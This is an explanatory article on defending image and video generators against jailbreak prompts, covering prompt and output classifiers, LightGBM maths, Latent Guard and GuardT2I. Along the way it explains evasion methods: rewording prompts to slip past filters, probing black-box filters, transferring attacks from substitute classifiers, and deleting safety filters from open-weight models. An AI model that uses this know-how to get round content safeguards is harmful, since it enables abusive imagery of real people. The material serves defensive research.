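# Adversarial training and classifier-based defences against jailbreaks of image and video generators

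## What is a jailbreak of an image or video generator, and where can a defence act?

An image or video generator is a model that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture or a short clip. Developers usually try to stop their generators from producing certain kinds of content, and a jailbreak prompt is one written to get that content anyway. The prohibited content differs between services. *T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve categories for video, including pornography, gore, copyright infringement, misinformation and the unauthorised use of a public figure's likeness. The categories are based on the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Llama 2 (Meta's language model) and on a survey of dozens of AI safety practitioners.

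Some defences leave the generator unchanged. A prompt classifier labels the prompt safe or unsafe before generation starts, and an output classifier does the same for the finished image or video. Other defences change the generator's weights. In adversarial training, the developer searches for inputs that defeat the model and trains it on them. Concept erasure changes the weights so that the generator no longer produces a chosen kind of content. Who can use each defence depends on how the generator turns a prompt into an image or video.

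### From prompt to pixels

Most current generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually remove it until a picture remains. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced the usual form of this design, which removes noise from a compressed array of numbers, called the latent, instead of from the pixels.

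The prompt goes first to the generator's text encoder, which turns it into embeddings, the vectors that represent text or images inside a model. Developers often use an existing model as the encoder. The open video generator in *Wan* (2025) uses umT5, a multilingual text model. The image generator in the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) uses Qwen3-VL, a full language model that also accepts images, with its weights frozen.

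Next comes the denoiser. During training, the developer takes the latent of a real picture, mixes in a known amount of noise and has the network guess that noise. In the version of Rombach and colleagues the training minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\, t,\, \tau_\theta(y)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

where $y$ is the prompt, $\tau_\theta(y)$ its embedding, $z_t$ the noisy latent at step $t$, $\epsilon$ the noise really added and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's guess. At generation time there is no real picture. The network starts from pure noise, takes away part of what it estimates to be noise, and repeats. Early diffusion models needed anything from 25 to 1,000 such passes. Kandinsky Lab's *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026), a generator of video with sound, gets by with 10. Both it and Wan use flow matching, a variant in which the network predicts the direction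 from noise to clean latent and not the noise itself, but the prompt still steers every pass.

It does so through attention. In the original design each position in the latent produces a query $Q$, the prompt's vectors produce keys $K$ and values $V$, and the layer computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V .$$

Each position receives a weighted mix of the prompt's vectors. The vectors that correlate most with the image features at that position get the heaviest weight, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains. The newer Qwen design runs text and image tokens through one shared transformer for the same purpose.

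The denoiser receives only the embedding vectors, not the words of the prompt, so two prompts with little wording in common may steer it towards much the same picture. Many jailbreaks exploit this by using wording that a text filter accepts but whose embedding still leads the denoiser to produce a prohibited image.

After the last denoising pass, a decoder converts the latent into pixels in a single step. Before then, an ordinary image classifier has only a partly denoised latent to examine.

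A video generator adds a time axis. The autoencoder in *Wan* (the encoder and decoder pair that moves between pixels and latent) shrinks a clip by a factor of 4 in time and 8 in each spatial direction, so a typical 81-frame clip at 1280 × 720 becomes 21 latent frames of 160 × 90. Other models compress more, and *FrameForge* (2026) gives factors of 4 in time and 16 in space for HunyuanVideo 1.5. Wan's denoiser then works on the whole clip together, with about 75,600 positions influencing one another in the 81-frame example. All the frames are finished together, so a defence cannot inspect a finished opening while the rest is still being generated. The latest systems also denoise a soundtrack alongside the picture. In *LTX-2* (2026), generation starts from noise in an audio latent and a video latent, and separate decoders then produce the clip and its sound. An output classifier that takes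 only frames as input misses the soundtrack.

### The two conditions

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *T2VShield*, a paper on defending text-to-video models, put the definition of a successful jailbreak into two formulas. Write $G$ for the generator, so that a prompt $\hat{x}$ yields a clip $\hat{v} = G(\hat{x})$ with frames $\hat{v}_1, \dots, \hat{v}_T$. Let $D$ be the score that the input filter assigns to the prompt and $R$ a score for how badly a single frame violates the rules. The prompt succeeds if

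$$D(\hat{x}) \le \tau_D \qquad \text{and} \qquad \exists\, t \in \{1,\dots,T\}:\; R(\hat{v}_t) \ge \tau_R .$$

This means the filter's score must not exceed $\tau_D$, the threshold above which the filter blocks the prompt, and at least one frame must reach $\tau_R$, the threshold at which it counts as a violation. For an image, $T$ is 1.

A jailbreak attempt fails if the filter blocks the prompt, or if the prompt gets through but the generator returns harmless footage. Miao and colleagues noticed that the second kind of failure made models with poor comprehension look safer on the subtler categories, because these models could not render what the prompt asked for. They expected risk to rise as models improved.

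Both conditions also depend on detectors and thresholds. Lowering $\tau_D$ makes the filter block more jailbreak prompts but also more harmless ones, which raises the false positive rate (the share of harmless prompts or outputs that a defence blocks or alters). Someone also has to choose $R$. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that yield prohibited content, and it has a definite value only for a stated judge, which may be a classifier, a language model or a panel of people.

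The formulas have no term for an output classifier, though on a service that runs one, the clip must also pass it before any user sees it. They also have no term for intent, so an innocent prompt that happens to produce a violent clip would satisfy both formulas. A service has to deal with that case even if nobody would call the prompt a jailbreak. And because $R$ takes one frame at a time, the definition misses harm that exists only in a sequence of frames. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models*, a survey by Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), avoids this last problem by scoring the harmfulness of the output as a whole, but it doesn't specify how to compute the score.

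### Before, inside and after generation

A defence can act on the prompt, the generator, or the finished output. Liu and colleagues count four levels because they treat the text encoder separately from the rest of the model. Liang and colleagues use three stages and rate nine methods by what each requires. Their ratings are grouped below by where each method acts.

| Position | Methods rated | Access to the generator | Training needed | Extra work per generation |
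|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Keyword list; toxicity model; breaking up sensitive words | None | No | Low to medium |
| Inside, with training | Adversarial training; unlearning (a form of concept erasure) | Weights | Yes | Not rated |
| Inside, without training | SAFREE, which filters the embedding and the latent | Text encoder and denoiser | No | Medium |
| After | Image classifier on frames; classifier on a description of the clip; review by GPT-4o | None | Yes for the two classifiers, no for GPT-4o | Low to high |

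As an exception to the first row, a prompt classifier that takes the generator's own embedding as input instead of the raw text needs access to the text encoder, although it still runs before generation. The same paper marks the training methods as unsuitable for commercial deployment. That is right for an outsider protecting somebody else's closed model, but the company that owns the model has the weights and can use all three positions at once.

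A check on the prompt takes little computation, but it has to predict what the generator will make of the text. A check on the output can examine the actual result, but *TrajShield* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the operator has by then used all the computation needed to generate it. If the check blocks a video, a considerable amount of computation is wasted.

None of this constrains a person who has the weights on their own machine. Stable Diffusion 1.4, the first version to reach a wide public, came with an output classifier that compared an embedding of the finished image with the embeddings of a set of concepts and blacked the image out if any similarity passed a threshold. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) reverse-engineered the filter in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* and found that it covered sexual content but not violence or gore. This gap mattered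 less than the fact that the filter was separate software wrapped around an open model. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) noted that users of open-source models could remove such filters by deleting a few lines of code.

In October 2026, Kandinsky Lab released the code and weights of its generator, which has up to 29 billion parameters, under the permissive MIT licence. When weights are open like this, a filter that is separate from them works only for users who choose to keep it. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found that a small number of open-weight video models had become the dominant tools for making photorealistic sexual video of people without their consent.

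For open models, the only defences that come with the download are those inside the weights, and a user can undo these by fine-tuning the model (training it further on their own data). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists among its priorities reliable ways to remove "nudification" and similar capabilities from models, with safeguards that survive such changes. Developers can also limit what a model learns by filtering its training data. The Qwen Team, for example, filtered its data for sexual and other inappropriate images before the first stage of training.

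### What the attacker has to work with

Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. A white-box attacker has its weights and gradients and can calculate how a small change to the prompt would shift the result. A black-box attacker has only inputs and outputs. The survey by Liu and colleagues adds a grey-box category for partial access.

Liang and colleagues assume a black-box attacker who knows nothing about the model's structure or its filter, but can submit any prompt, see the result and revise. This is the realistic case for a commercial service. The attacker can still learn something about where the thresholds are from every refusal and every returned clip.

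Attackers often have white-box access to some parts of a system and black-box access to others, as when a company runs an open-weight generator behind a private classifier. Even if the generator is closed, the attacker may have a public copy of the text encoder it uses. When a paper reports that a defence held, it therefore helps to check first which parts of the system the attacker could see, and then whether the attack was adaptive, meaning designed or tuned against that defence.

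Adversarial prompts fall into a few broad families. In token search, an automated procedure tries changes to the prompt and keeps those that improve a score measuring progress towards the attacker's goal, whether or not the result reads as normal language. In rewriting, a language model rephrases a prohibited request as fluent text that a filter is less likely to flag. In indirect description, the prompt implies the prohibited scene without naming it.

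A check for unnatural wording has some chance of catching text that no person would write. It doesn't help against fluent rewriting or indirect description, which also give a keyword list little to match. To catch these, the defender needs a model of what the prompt means or, better, of what the generator will produce from it.

### What changes when the picture moves

The phrase "at least one frame" in the definition makes video hard to check, because a single harmful frame is enough, and at 25 frames a second it lasts only 0.04 seconds. Liang and colleagues report that harmful content in the clips they studied tended to occupy a few frames or short intervals, scattered irregularly. Checks that sample frames can easily miss it. The evaluation procedure of Miao and colleagues, for instance, takes one frame per second, which at that frame rate leaves 24 out of every 25 unexamined. An operator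 can sample more densely, but must then examine more frames of every harmless clip too.

Harm may also be absent from every single frame. Miao and colleagues call this temporal risk and distinguish an action whose frames are innocuous one by one, an object that gradually turns into something else, and separate elements, such as successive subtitles, that become objectionable only when joined up. Zou and colleagues give it a formula. Where the per-frame definition takes the worst score over frames, theirs takes the worst over stretches of video:

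$$R_{\text{dyn}}(v) = \max_{1 \le t_1 \le t_2 \le T} S_{\text{dyn}}(v_{t_1:t_2})$$

Here $S_{\text{dyn}}$ is 1 if the stretch from frame $t_1$ to frame $t_2$ is unsafe and 0 otherwise.

Zou and colleagues are mainly concerned with harm that the prompt doesn't describe but the video generator adds, which they call temporally emergent risk. A video prompt rarely spells out everything that happens, so the generator has to fill several seconds with plausible motion. If the prompt describes only two people in a tense situation, the generator may continue the scene into violence. Searching the prompt for forbidden words will not detect this risk, because the prompt doesn't contain them.

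They also claim that the problem has no counterpart in images, because everything relevant to a still picture's safety must be explicit in its prompt. That seems too strong, since image generators also fill in unstated detail, and indirect description would not work if they did not. The difference is better seen as one of degree, because the model has to supply much more for a clip, including the order of events.

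Generated video is hard to check because an 81-frame clip contains 3,321 continuous stretches of frames, and none of them exist until the computationally intensive work is done. Before any frame is generated, Zou and colleagues therefore have a language model describe in text how the scene would probably unfold. The defence then depends on how accurately that model predicts what the video generator will produce.

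## How do LightGBM and other text classifiers screen prompts?

Most prompt filters label a prompt from its wording alone, without predicting the finished video, and usually take less than a tenth of a second. The simplest is a list of forbidden words, and the one that needs the most computation is a large language model used as a classifier. LightGBM, an open-source library that trains large collections of decision trees, falls between the two. It learns from labelled examples, as a neural network does, but runs on an ordinary processor.

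### Keyword lists and toxicity models

A keyword list blocks any prompt that contains a listed word or phrase. The operator can explain every decision and add new words quickly, but the list's performance depends on how well it fits the prompts users send. For the preprint *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues collected 6,432 prompts in 14 categories of risk, from explicit pornography to company logos. They found the existing public keyword lists too narrow and wrote their own. They then had Stable Diffusion 1.4 make two images for each prompt, and counted the prompt as successful if a multimodal language model found the prohibited content in at least one. The list reduced the share of successful prompts from 79.0% with no filter to 11.9%, and they report a detection accuracy of 92.9%.

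These conditions favour the list because the same people wrote it and assembled the prompts. The success rates also cover only risky prompts, so they don't measure how many harmless ones the list would block. For example, a list that contains "blood" would block a request for a bowl of blood oranges.

A toxicity model is a classifier trained on text, often online comments, that people have rated as abusive or not. It can flag insults that no list contains, but it can miss a prompt that describes a prohibited picture in polite language. Zhang and colleagues tested a related model, a published classifier for sexual and otherwise offensive text. It let 17.0% of the prompts succeed on average, but the rate was 62.7% for logos and 58.8% for cartoon characters, whose names aren't offensive. The keyword list's rates for those two categories were 2.3% and 3.0%. The classifier did better than the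 list on weapons and conflict, with 11.0% against 22.2%.

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, ran into a more extreme mismatch when they tested filters for chatbots. Llama Guard 3, a content classifier from Meta, labelled practically all of their jailbreak prompts as safe. Most of those prompts told the chatbot to set its instructions aside, and none of the classifier's 14 categories covers that. Toxicity is also hard to learn from words alone. A simple word-frequency model scored an F1 of about 0.51 on it whether it had 100 features or 20,000. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged prompts that deserve it, and recall, the share of bad prompts that the filter flags; 1 is perfect.)

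Keyword lists and text classifiers fail against different attacks. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, invented words found by an automated token search got past the keyword list but did worst against the text classifier, because they still resembled the risky words in meaning. Prompts rewritten fluently by a language model got past the classifier.

### From words to numbers

Before a tree can do anything with a prompt, the developer has to turn the text into a row of numbers, the features. The usual choice is a weighted word count called TF-IDF (term frequency, inverse document frequency). In its basic form the feature for a word $w$ is

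$$x_w = \mathrm{tf}(w)\cdot\log\frac{N}{\mathrm{df}(w)}$$

where $\mathrm{tf}(w)$ is how often the word occurs in the prompt, $N$ the number of training prompts and $\mathrm{df}(w)$ the number of them that contain the word. A word that occurs in every prompt gets a weight of zero, and a rare one gets a high weight. Majhi and colleagues count single words and pairs of words, and also runs of three to five characters, which partly survive a misspelling. That makes about 20,000 features. They add eight that describe the shape of the text, such as its length, its share of capitals and how much it repeats itself.

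The developer can instead use a sentence embedding, a few hundred numbers from a pretrained language model that places texts of similar meaning close together. Embeddings don't automatically improve detection, although they should help with synonyms. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, trained LightGBM on both kinds of features to recognise known chatbot jailbreaks. It missed 6.6% of them with TF-IDF and 21.5% with embeddings from BERT, an older language model. BERT itself missed only 1.7% when fine-tuned end to end, which let training adapt the embeddings to the task.

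A third option is to have other models score the prompt on qualities that people understand. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a chatbot that plays patients for medical students. The classifier receives only four scores per message, for professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and contextual distraction. Small language models trained on the ratings of six human annotators produce these scores. People can easily follow the classifier's decisions, but it can't use any information that the four scores leave out.

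### Gradient boosting, step by step

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the features, such as whether the weight of a certain word exceeds 0.2. Each prompt ends up in one leaf of the tree, and each leaf holds a number. A single tree is a crude classifier. Gradient boosting trains hundreds of them in sequence, each one to correct the errors that remain after the previous ones, and adds up their leaf values into a score $F$. The logistic function turns the score into a probability that the prompt is a jailbreak:

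$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-F}}$$

Let $y$ be 1 for a jailbreak and 0 for a harmless prompt. The usual training loss is $-\left[y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\right]$, which is small when $p$ is close to $y$. To build the next tree, the algorithm needs the first and second derivatives of this loss with respect to the score, which come out very simply:

$$g = p - y, \qquad h = p(1-p).$$

The gradient $g$ is the current error. A jailbreak that the model rates at $p = 0.1$ has $g = -0.9$, while one rated at $p = 0.95$ has $g = -0.05$. The curvature $h$ measures how fast the gradient changes with the score, and it reaches its maximum of 0.25 at $p = 0.5$.

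Suppose the new tree puts a group of prompts into one leaf and adds the same value $w$ to all their scores. Let $G$ and $H$ be the sums of their gradients and curvatures. To a second-order approximation the loss changes by

$$G\,w + \tfrac{1}{2}(H+\lambda)\,w^2$$

where $\lambda$ is a penalty that discourages large leaf values. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value for the leaf:

$$w^{*} = -\frac{G}{H+\lambda}.$$

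With that value the leaf lowers the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}G^2/(H+\lambda)$. The algorithm can therefore compare possible tests by how much a split into a left and a right group would gain over leaving the group whole:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{G_L^2}{H_L+\lambda}+\frac{G_R^2}{H_R+\lambda}-\frac{G^2}{H+\lambda}\right]-\gamma$$

Here $\gamma$ is a fixed charge for each extra leaf.

If two of four training prompts are jailbreaks, the model starts at $p = 0.5$ for all four, which is a score of 0. The jailbreaks have gradient $-0.5$, the harmless prompts $+0.5$, and every curvature is 0.25. If a certain word occurs in both jailbreaks and in neither harmless prompt, a split on that word puts the jailbreaks in a leaf with $G = -1$ and $H = 0.5$. With $\lambda = 1$, that leaf's value is $1/1.5 \approx 0.667$, and the harmless leaf's is $-0.667$. If $\gamma$ is 0, this split gains 0.667.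 A split that separated only one jailbreak from the other three prompts would gain 0.171. A split that left a jailbreak and a harmless prompt on each side would gain nothing, because their gradients cancel.

The algorithm adds only a fraction of the leaf value, set by the learning rate. At a rate of 0.1, the jailbreaks' score rises to 0.067 and their probability to about 0.517, while the harmless prompts' probability drops to about 0.483. The next tree is fitted to the new errors, and if it makes the same split, it raises the jailbreaks' probability to about 0.533. Small steps limit the influence of any one tree, which may have fitted noise in the data.

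For their smaller datasets, Majhi and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.05 and up to 2,000 trees, and stopped early if 50 rounds brought no improvement on separate validation data. They also required at least 20 training prompts in every leaf, which would forbid the split in the example. More importantly, a word found in fewer than 20 training prompts can never get its own leaf, however dangerous it is. To set the threshold at which the filter blocks a prompt, they tried every value from 0.05 to 0.95 and kept the one with the best F1 on the validation data. For their main dataset, this threshold was 0.33.

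### What LightGBM adds

Finding the best split is the slow part. The main experiment of Majhi and colleagues used about 20,000 features and 27,641 training prompts, so the table of features has some 550 million cells, nearly all of them zero. LightGBM, which Guolin Ke and colleagues introduced in 2017, speeds up the search.

LightGBM first sorts the values of each feature into bins, at most 255 by default. It then builds a histogram by adding up the gradients and curvatures in each bin, and considers only the boundaries between bins as possible thresholds. When it splits a group, it builds a histogram for only one of the two new groups and subtracts that histogram from the parent's to get the other.

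LightGBM also grows trees leaf by leaf, always splitting whichever leaf in the tree would give the largest gain. Many older programs instead split every leaf on one level before starting the next. For the same number of leaves, LightGBM's method usually lowers the loss more, but the tree can become deep and lopsided and overfit a small training set. The developer therefore caps the number of leaves. Majhi and colleagues set this cap at 127 for their smaller datasets.

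LightGBM can use gradient-based sampling to reduce the number of prompts it processes during training. It keeps all the prompts with large gradients, because the model still gets those wrong, and only a random sample of the rest. If it keeps the top 20% and samples another 10% of the data, it multiplies the gradients and curvatures of the sampled prompts by $0.8/0.1 = 8$ so that they represent the 80% they were drawn from.

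Feature bundling reduces the number of columns LightGBM has to process, and it suits text particularly well because two rare words seldom occur in the same prompt. LightGBM can merge their columns into one and give each word its own range of values, for example bins 1 to 10 for the first and 11 to 20 for the second.

All of this reduces the compute needed for training, which helps an operator who has to retrain the filter whenever a new kind of attack appears, but it does not improve how well the trees model language.

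### How well it works on chatbot prompts

There seems to be no published test of LightGBM on prompts for image or video generators. Studies of image generators have tended to use neural text classifiers. *InGuard* (2026), for instance, compares its own method with two multilingual language models, mE5 and mBERT, which it treats as conventional text filters. The nearest evidence for LightGBM comes from chatbots and only partly applies to image generators. Hawkins and colleagues found that the most common words in chatbot jailbreaks include "openai", "ethical" and "guidelines". In many such prompts, the user argues with the chatbot about its rules. A jailbreak prompt for an image generator only has to describe a picture, so a filter for it would have to learn different words.

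Majhi and colleagues pooled nine public collections of prompts and removed duplicates, which left 43,523 prompts, 55% of them jailbreaks. In one test, they mixed the collections before splitting them into training and test data. In the other, they trained on four collections and tested on the remaining five. The table gives F1 for both tests and costs estimated from cloud list prices.

| Model | Familiar sources | Unseen sources | Time per prompt | Cost per million prompts |
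|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM on word counts | 0.964 | 0.424 | 3.4 ms | $0.17 |
| LightGBM | 0.968 | 0.412 | 49.4 ms | $2.77 |
| Mamba-130M, a small neural language model | 0.960 | 0.981 | 24.3 ms | $6.80 |
| Gemma-2-2B, a larger one, fine-tuned | 0.974 | 0.795 | 48.5 ms | $13.54 |

On prompts from familiar sources, LightGBM missed 131 of 3,168 jailbreaks and flagged 68 of 2,756 harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 2.5%. On a service where jailbreaks are rare, that rate could produce more false alarms than correct detections. The linear SVM (support vector machine), which adds up weighted features, came within half a point of LightGBM's F1 score in a fifteenth of the time. If the features are word counts, a weighted sum seems to capture most of the useful information, and LightGBM's decision trees add little.

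LightGBM found only 26.0% of the jailbreaks from unseen sources. The F1 scores in that column are hard to compare because 97% of the test prompts were jailbreaks, so a filter that blocked everything would score 0.985. Mamba's 0.981 is therefore less impressive than it looks, and Mamba wrongly flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts. It was also trained on about a million examples, compared with 30,763 for LightGBM.

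Majhi and colleagues built a pipeline that passes a prompt from LightGBM to Mamba, a better model, if LightGBM's probability is within 0.15 of one half. This could make up for LightGBM's low recall if the attacks it missed fell within that range. But LightGBM confidently classified 72.2% of the unseen attacks as harmless, so they never reached Mamba, and F1 rose only from 0.435 to 0.573. LightGBM misses them because a word that was absent from the training data has no column in its feature table, so it can't distinguish a prompt made up of new words from one with no suspicious words.

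Hawkins and colleagues got much better results. They removed one type of jailbreak at a time, such as role play or ethical appeals, from the training data and tested a fine-tuned BERT on the removed type. It missed between 0% and 8% of those prompts. They didn't repeat the test with LightGBM. The results probably differ because the two studies tested different kinds of novelty. Three of the five types in the BERT experiment belong to one family, so close relatives of each stayed in the training data. Ethical appeals, the type least like the others, had the highest miss rate. A classifier had also assigned most of the type labels, with just over 80% accuracy, so some examples of each "unseen" type probably stayed in the training data. Testing on a dataset that other people built for another purpose is a bigger change, and closer to the conditions a deployed filter works in.

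LightGBM's main advantage is handling thousands of features, which doesn't help when there are only four. Nguyen and colleagues compared seven classifiers on their clinical chatbot, and LightGBM had the second-lowest F1 on the final test, 0.742 against 0.781 for the best, a random forest (many independently trained trees that vote). But the test was small. The published rates imply that LightGBM caught 49 of 61 jailbreaks with 22 false alarms, while the random forest caught 50 with 17 false alarms. The study's definition of a jailbreak is also unusually broad and includes messages that are merely unprofessional or off-topic.

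### Training on adversarial prompts

The obvious remedy for missed attacks is to put them into the training set. Adversarial training of a prompt classifier is a loop. The developer trains the classifier, searches for prompts that it passes but that still make the generator produce prohibited content, labels these as unsafe, adds them to the data and trains again. Written as a formula, the aim is

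$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless } x}\,\ell(\theta; x, 0) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{jailbreak } x}\,\max_{x' \in A(x)} \ell(\theta; x', 1)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters and $A(x)$ is the set of all rewordings of $x$ that still produce the prohibited result. Nobody can compute the inner maximum, since the rewordings are practically unlimited. The developer replaces it with whatever the available attack methods find.

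Boosted trees respond strongly to such examples. A newly added jailbreak that the model rated at 0.05 has a gradient of $-0.95$, nineteen times that of one it already rates at 0.95, so the next trees mostly separate the new prompts from harmless ones. The developer should also add harmless prompts in the same style, or the trees may learn the style and block any prompt written that way.

Many papers use a weaker version of adversarial training, in which they train on a fixed collection of adversarial prompts without searching for new ones between rounds. *SafeGuider* (2025), a defence for image generators, trains its classifier on harmless and adversarial prompts and averages the loss over each group separately, so that the larger group doesn't dominate. It reports good results on attacks outside its training data, though it classifies embeddings rather than word counts. Hawkins and colleagues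 enlarged their training set by translating prompts into Spanish and back and by swapping in synonyms. This is ordinary data augmentation, because they didn't choose the changes based on what currently defeats the model.

Training a filter on examples of an attack may greatly improve its detection of that attack, judging by figures from Majhi and colleagues. They randomly altered characters in their prompts and reported an F1 of 0.948 for LightGBM on the result. Two of their appendices give about 0.35 for what appears to be the same test, and they don't explain the difference. Elsewhere they list altered training prompts and a separate decision threshold for them, so the higher figure most likely belongs to a model trained on altered text and the lower one to a model trained on clean text. If so, training on altered prompts raised the filter's F1 against this attack from about 0.35 to 0.948.

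The gain doesn't extend far beyond the attacks in the training set. Fine-tuned Gemma scored 0.795 on the unseen collections, but 0.997 when its training data included prompts from those collections. The second model had probably trained on many of the test prompts, since both splits of the data come from one pool, and this would inflate its score. Word-count features generalise even less well, because a new disguise with new vocabulary leaves the counts for the words learned in training at zero.

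Retraining can also make a classifier worse at detecting other kinds of harmful text. Mamba's F1 on toxic comments fell from 0.628 to 0.301 after its final training stage, which used jailbreaks. LightGBM operators can avoid this by training from scratch on the old and new data together, which is practical because LightGBM trains so quickly.

### Summarising the prompt first

A defender can try to remove a prompt's disguise before classifying it, instead of training the classifier to recognise every disguise. *Finding a Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Cooper, Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2024) does this for image prompts. It targets attacks that use a language model to spread a prohibited request through a long, innocent-looking description. The defence summarises the prompt and classifies the summary.

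The dataset started with 100 inappropriate prompts and 900 harmless ones from real users. A language model rewrote all of the inappropriate prompts and half of the harmless ones in the style of the attack, and 940 prompts remained after failures were removed. Including rewritten harmless prompts was a good precaution, because a classifier could not succeed just by flagging the style. F1 for a small transformer classifier rose from 0.94 on the full prompts to 0.98 on summaries from a small summarising model. F1 for GPT-4o, given two examples and no training, rose from 0.49 to 0.81.

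The published rates imply that the test set contained only 24 inappropriate prompts, so the trained classifier's improvement was from 22 caught to all 24. Summarising the prompts reduced the number of harmless ones that GPT-4o wrongly flagged from 47 to 4, but also reduced the number of inappropriate ones it caught from 23 to 19.

Cooper and colleagues tested only one kind of attack, which was not tuned against the summariser. An attacker who knows about the summariser could target it, because the classifier never receives what the summariser drops. Still, summarising has an advantage over adding examples to the training set, because it relies on a general property of the disguise, its padding, rather than on particular words.

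### Attackers who do not need gradients

White-box attacks that follow gradients need a smooth score, which a neural classifier has. A tree ensemble's score is constant between thresholds and jumps at them, so its gradient with respect to the features is zero almost everywhere and these attacks fail. The trees still misclassify some prompts, which an attacker can find by other methods.

An attacker can look for prompts that get past a filter by submitting many and watching which ones it blocks. A keyword list, like LightGBM, has no gradient to follow, but Zhang and colleagues found that attack prompts still got past their keyword list in several categories of risk. The search would be much easier if a service returned the classifier's probability as well as its verdict.

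An attacker can also train a substitute for the filter, search for prompts that defeat it, and try those prompts on the real filter. The substitute is a smooth classifier trained on public data or on the filter's past decisions. This method works to the extent that the two models make the same mistakes. Counts published by Majhi and colleagues suggest that a very simple substitute might be enough. Their linear SVM on word counts, which has a usable gradient unlike LightGBM, disagreed with LightGBM on only 148 of 5,924 test prompts. Each model made roughly 200 errors, so they must have shared more than half of them. None of these prompts came from an attack, so the overlap is only a rough guide to how well an attack would transfer.

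The overlap in errors was much smaller between models with different inputs. Mamba, which processes the text as a sequence, and an SVM that uses word counts had only 23% of their errors in common. A defender who wants a second filter that fails on different prompts should therefore change the classifier's input, not just the algorithm.

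## What does a classifier gain by reading the generator's own text representation?

A separate text filter classifies its own representation of the prompt, but the denoiser works from the generator's embedding. *Mind the Gap* (2026), mainly an attack paper, found that attackers can exploit this mismatch to get prompts past filters. It suggests aligning the two representations or coordinating protection across the whole pipeline.

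The most direct way to align the classifier with the generator is to use the generator's own text embedding as the classifier's input. This adds little computation, because the generator has to compute the embedding anyway. The classifier can be very small, since the text encoder has already done most of the text processing.

### Comparing the prompt with a list of concepts

*Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) keeps the keyword list but compares embeddings instead of matching words. The operator lists concepts to block, and the generator's text encoder encodes both the concepts and the prompt. The encoder is the text half of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Stable Diffusion also uses this encoder.

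Comparing the raw embeddings doesn't work well. On prompts that named a blocked concept outright, CLIP similarity classified 62.8% correctly, and on attack prompts 50.4%, which is about chance. The other words in the prompt have too much influence on the result. Latent Guard therefore adds a small attention layer in which the concept supplies the query and the prompt's tokens supply the keys and values, so that the tokens related to the concept get the most weight. The layer produces a vector $h_{p,c}$ for the prompt in the light of concept $c$, and the filter blocks the prompt if

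$$\min_{c}\; D_{\cos}(h_c,\, h_{p,c}) < \gamma$$

where $h_c$ is the concept's own vector, $D_{\cos}$ the cosine distance and $\gamma$ a threshold.

To train the layer, a language model wrote prompts around each harmful concept and then rewrote each one without the concept, changing as little else as possible. Training pulls the first version towards the concept's vector and pushes the second away. Because the two versions are otherwise so similar, the layer has to find the concept itself and can't rely on the general scene. Without the harmless versions, the AUROC on prompts that used synonyms fell from 0.914 to 0.607. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance.)

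The resulting dataset has 723 concepts and 226,104 prompts. Latent Guard's accuracy was 86.8% on prompts that named the concept, 82.8% on synonyms and 82.9% on attack prompts. A keyword list with the same concepts scored 80.5%, 54.9% and 58.7%. Latent Guard did almost as well on 145 concepts that were absent from its training, so an operator can add a concept without retraining. The attack disguised the words but kept the prompt's embedding close to the original in the same encoder that Latent Guard uses, which makes the result on attack prompts less impressive.

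Latent Guard's accuracy was lower on prompts that other researchers had collected, at 79.4% on one set and 70.1% on another, even with the threshold tuned to each set. With half the concepts removed from its list, accuracy fell to 60.0% and 62.9%. Like a keyword list, Latent Guard depends on somebody having listed the right concepts. It needs very little compute, with 1.3 million parameters and a running time of about a millisecond per prompt for 578 concepts.

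### Translating the embedding back into words

In *GuardT2I*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to turn the embedding back into a sentence. The sentence should be close to what the user typed if the prompt is ordinary, but if the prompt is disguised, it should describe in plain words what the denoiser would receive.

The training data are 10 million image captions, including sexual ones but no adversarial prompts. For a caption with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$ and embedding $e$, training minimises

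$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_0,\dots,y_{t-1};\, e)$$

where $y_0$ marks the start of the sentence. The model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it and the embedding. Two checks follow. The first searches the translated sentence for 25 forbidden words, and the second measures how similar the sentence is to the original prompt. A low similarity suggests a disguise.

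The similarity check contributes most of GuardT2I's detection performance. Over four sets of attack prompts, the word search alone had an average AUROC of 0.597, the similarity check alone 0.946, and the two together 0.956. But if a prompt states its purpose openly, the language model reproduces it nearly unchanged, so only the word search can catch it. GuardT2I missed a request for a fake news photograph of Donald Trump because his name wasn't on the word list. The similarity check can also flag harmless prompts with rare terms that the language model fails to reproduce.

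At a threshold that caught 95% of attack prompts, GuardT2I wrongly flagged an average of 19.3% of harmless prompts across six test sets, ranging from 0.35% to 41.7%. That is too many for a public service, although OpenAI's moderation filter averaged 27.6% and the other filters tested did worse. The check takes 0.059 seconds and can run while the image is being generated. It also gives moderators a readable reason for each decision instead of only a probability.

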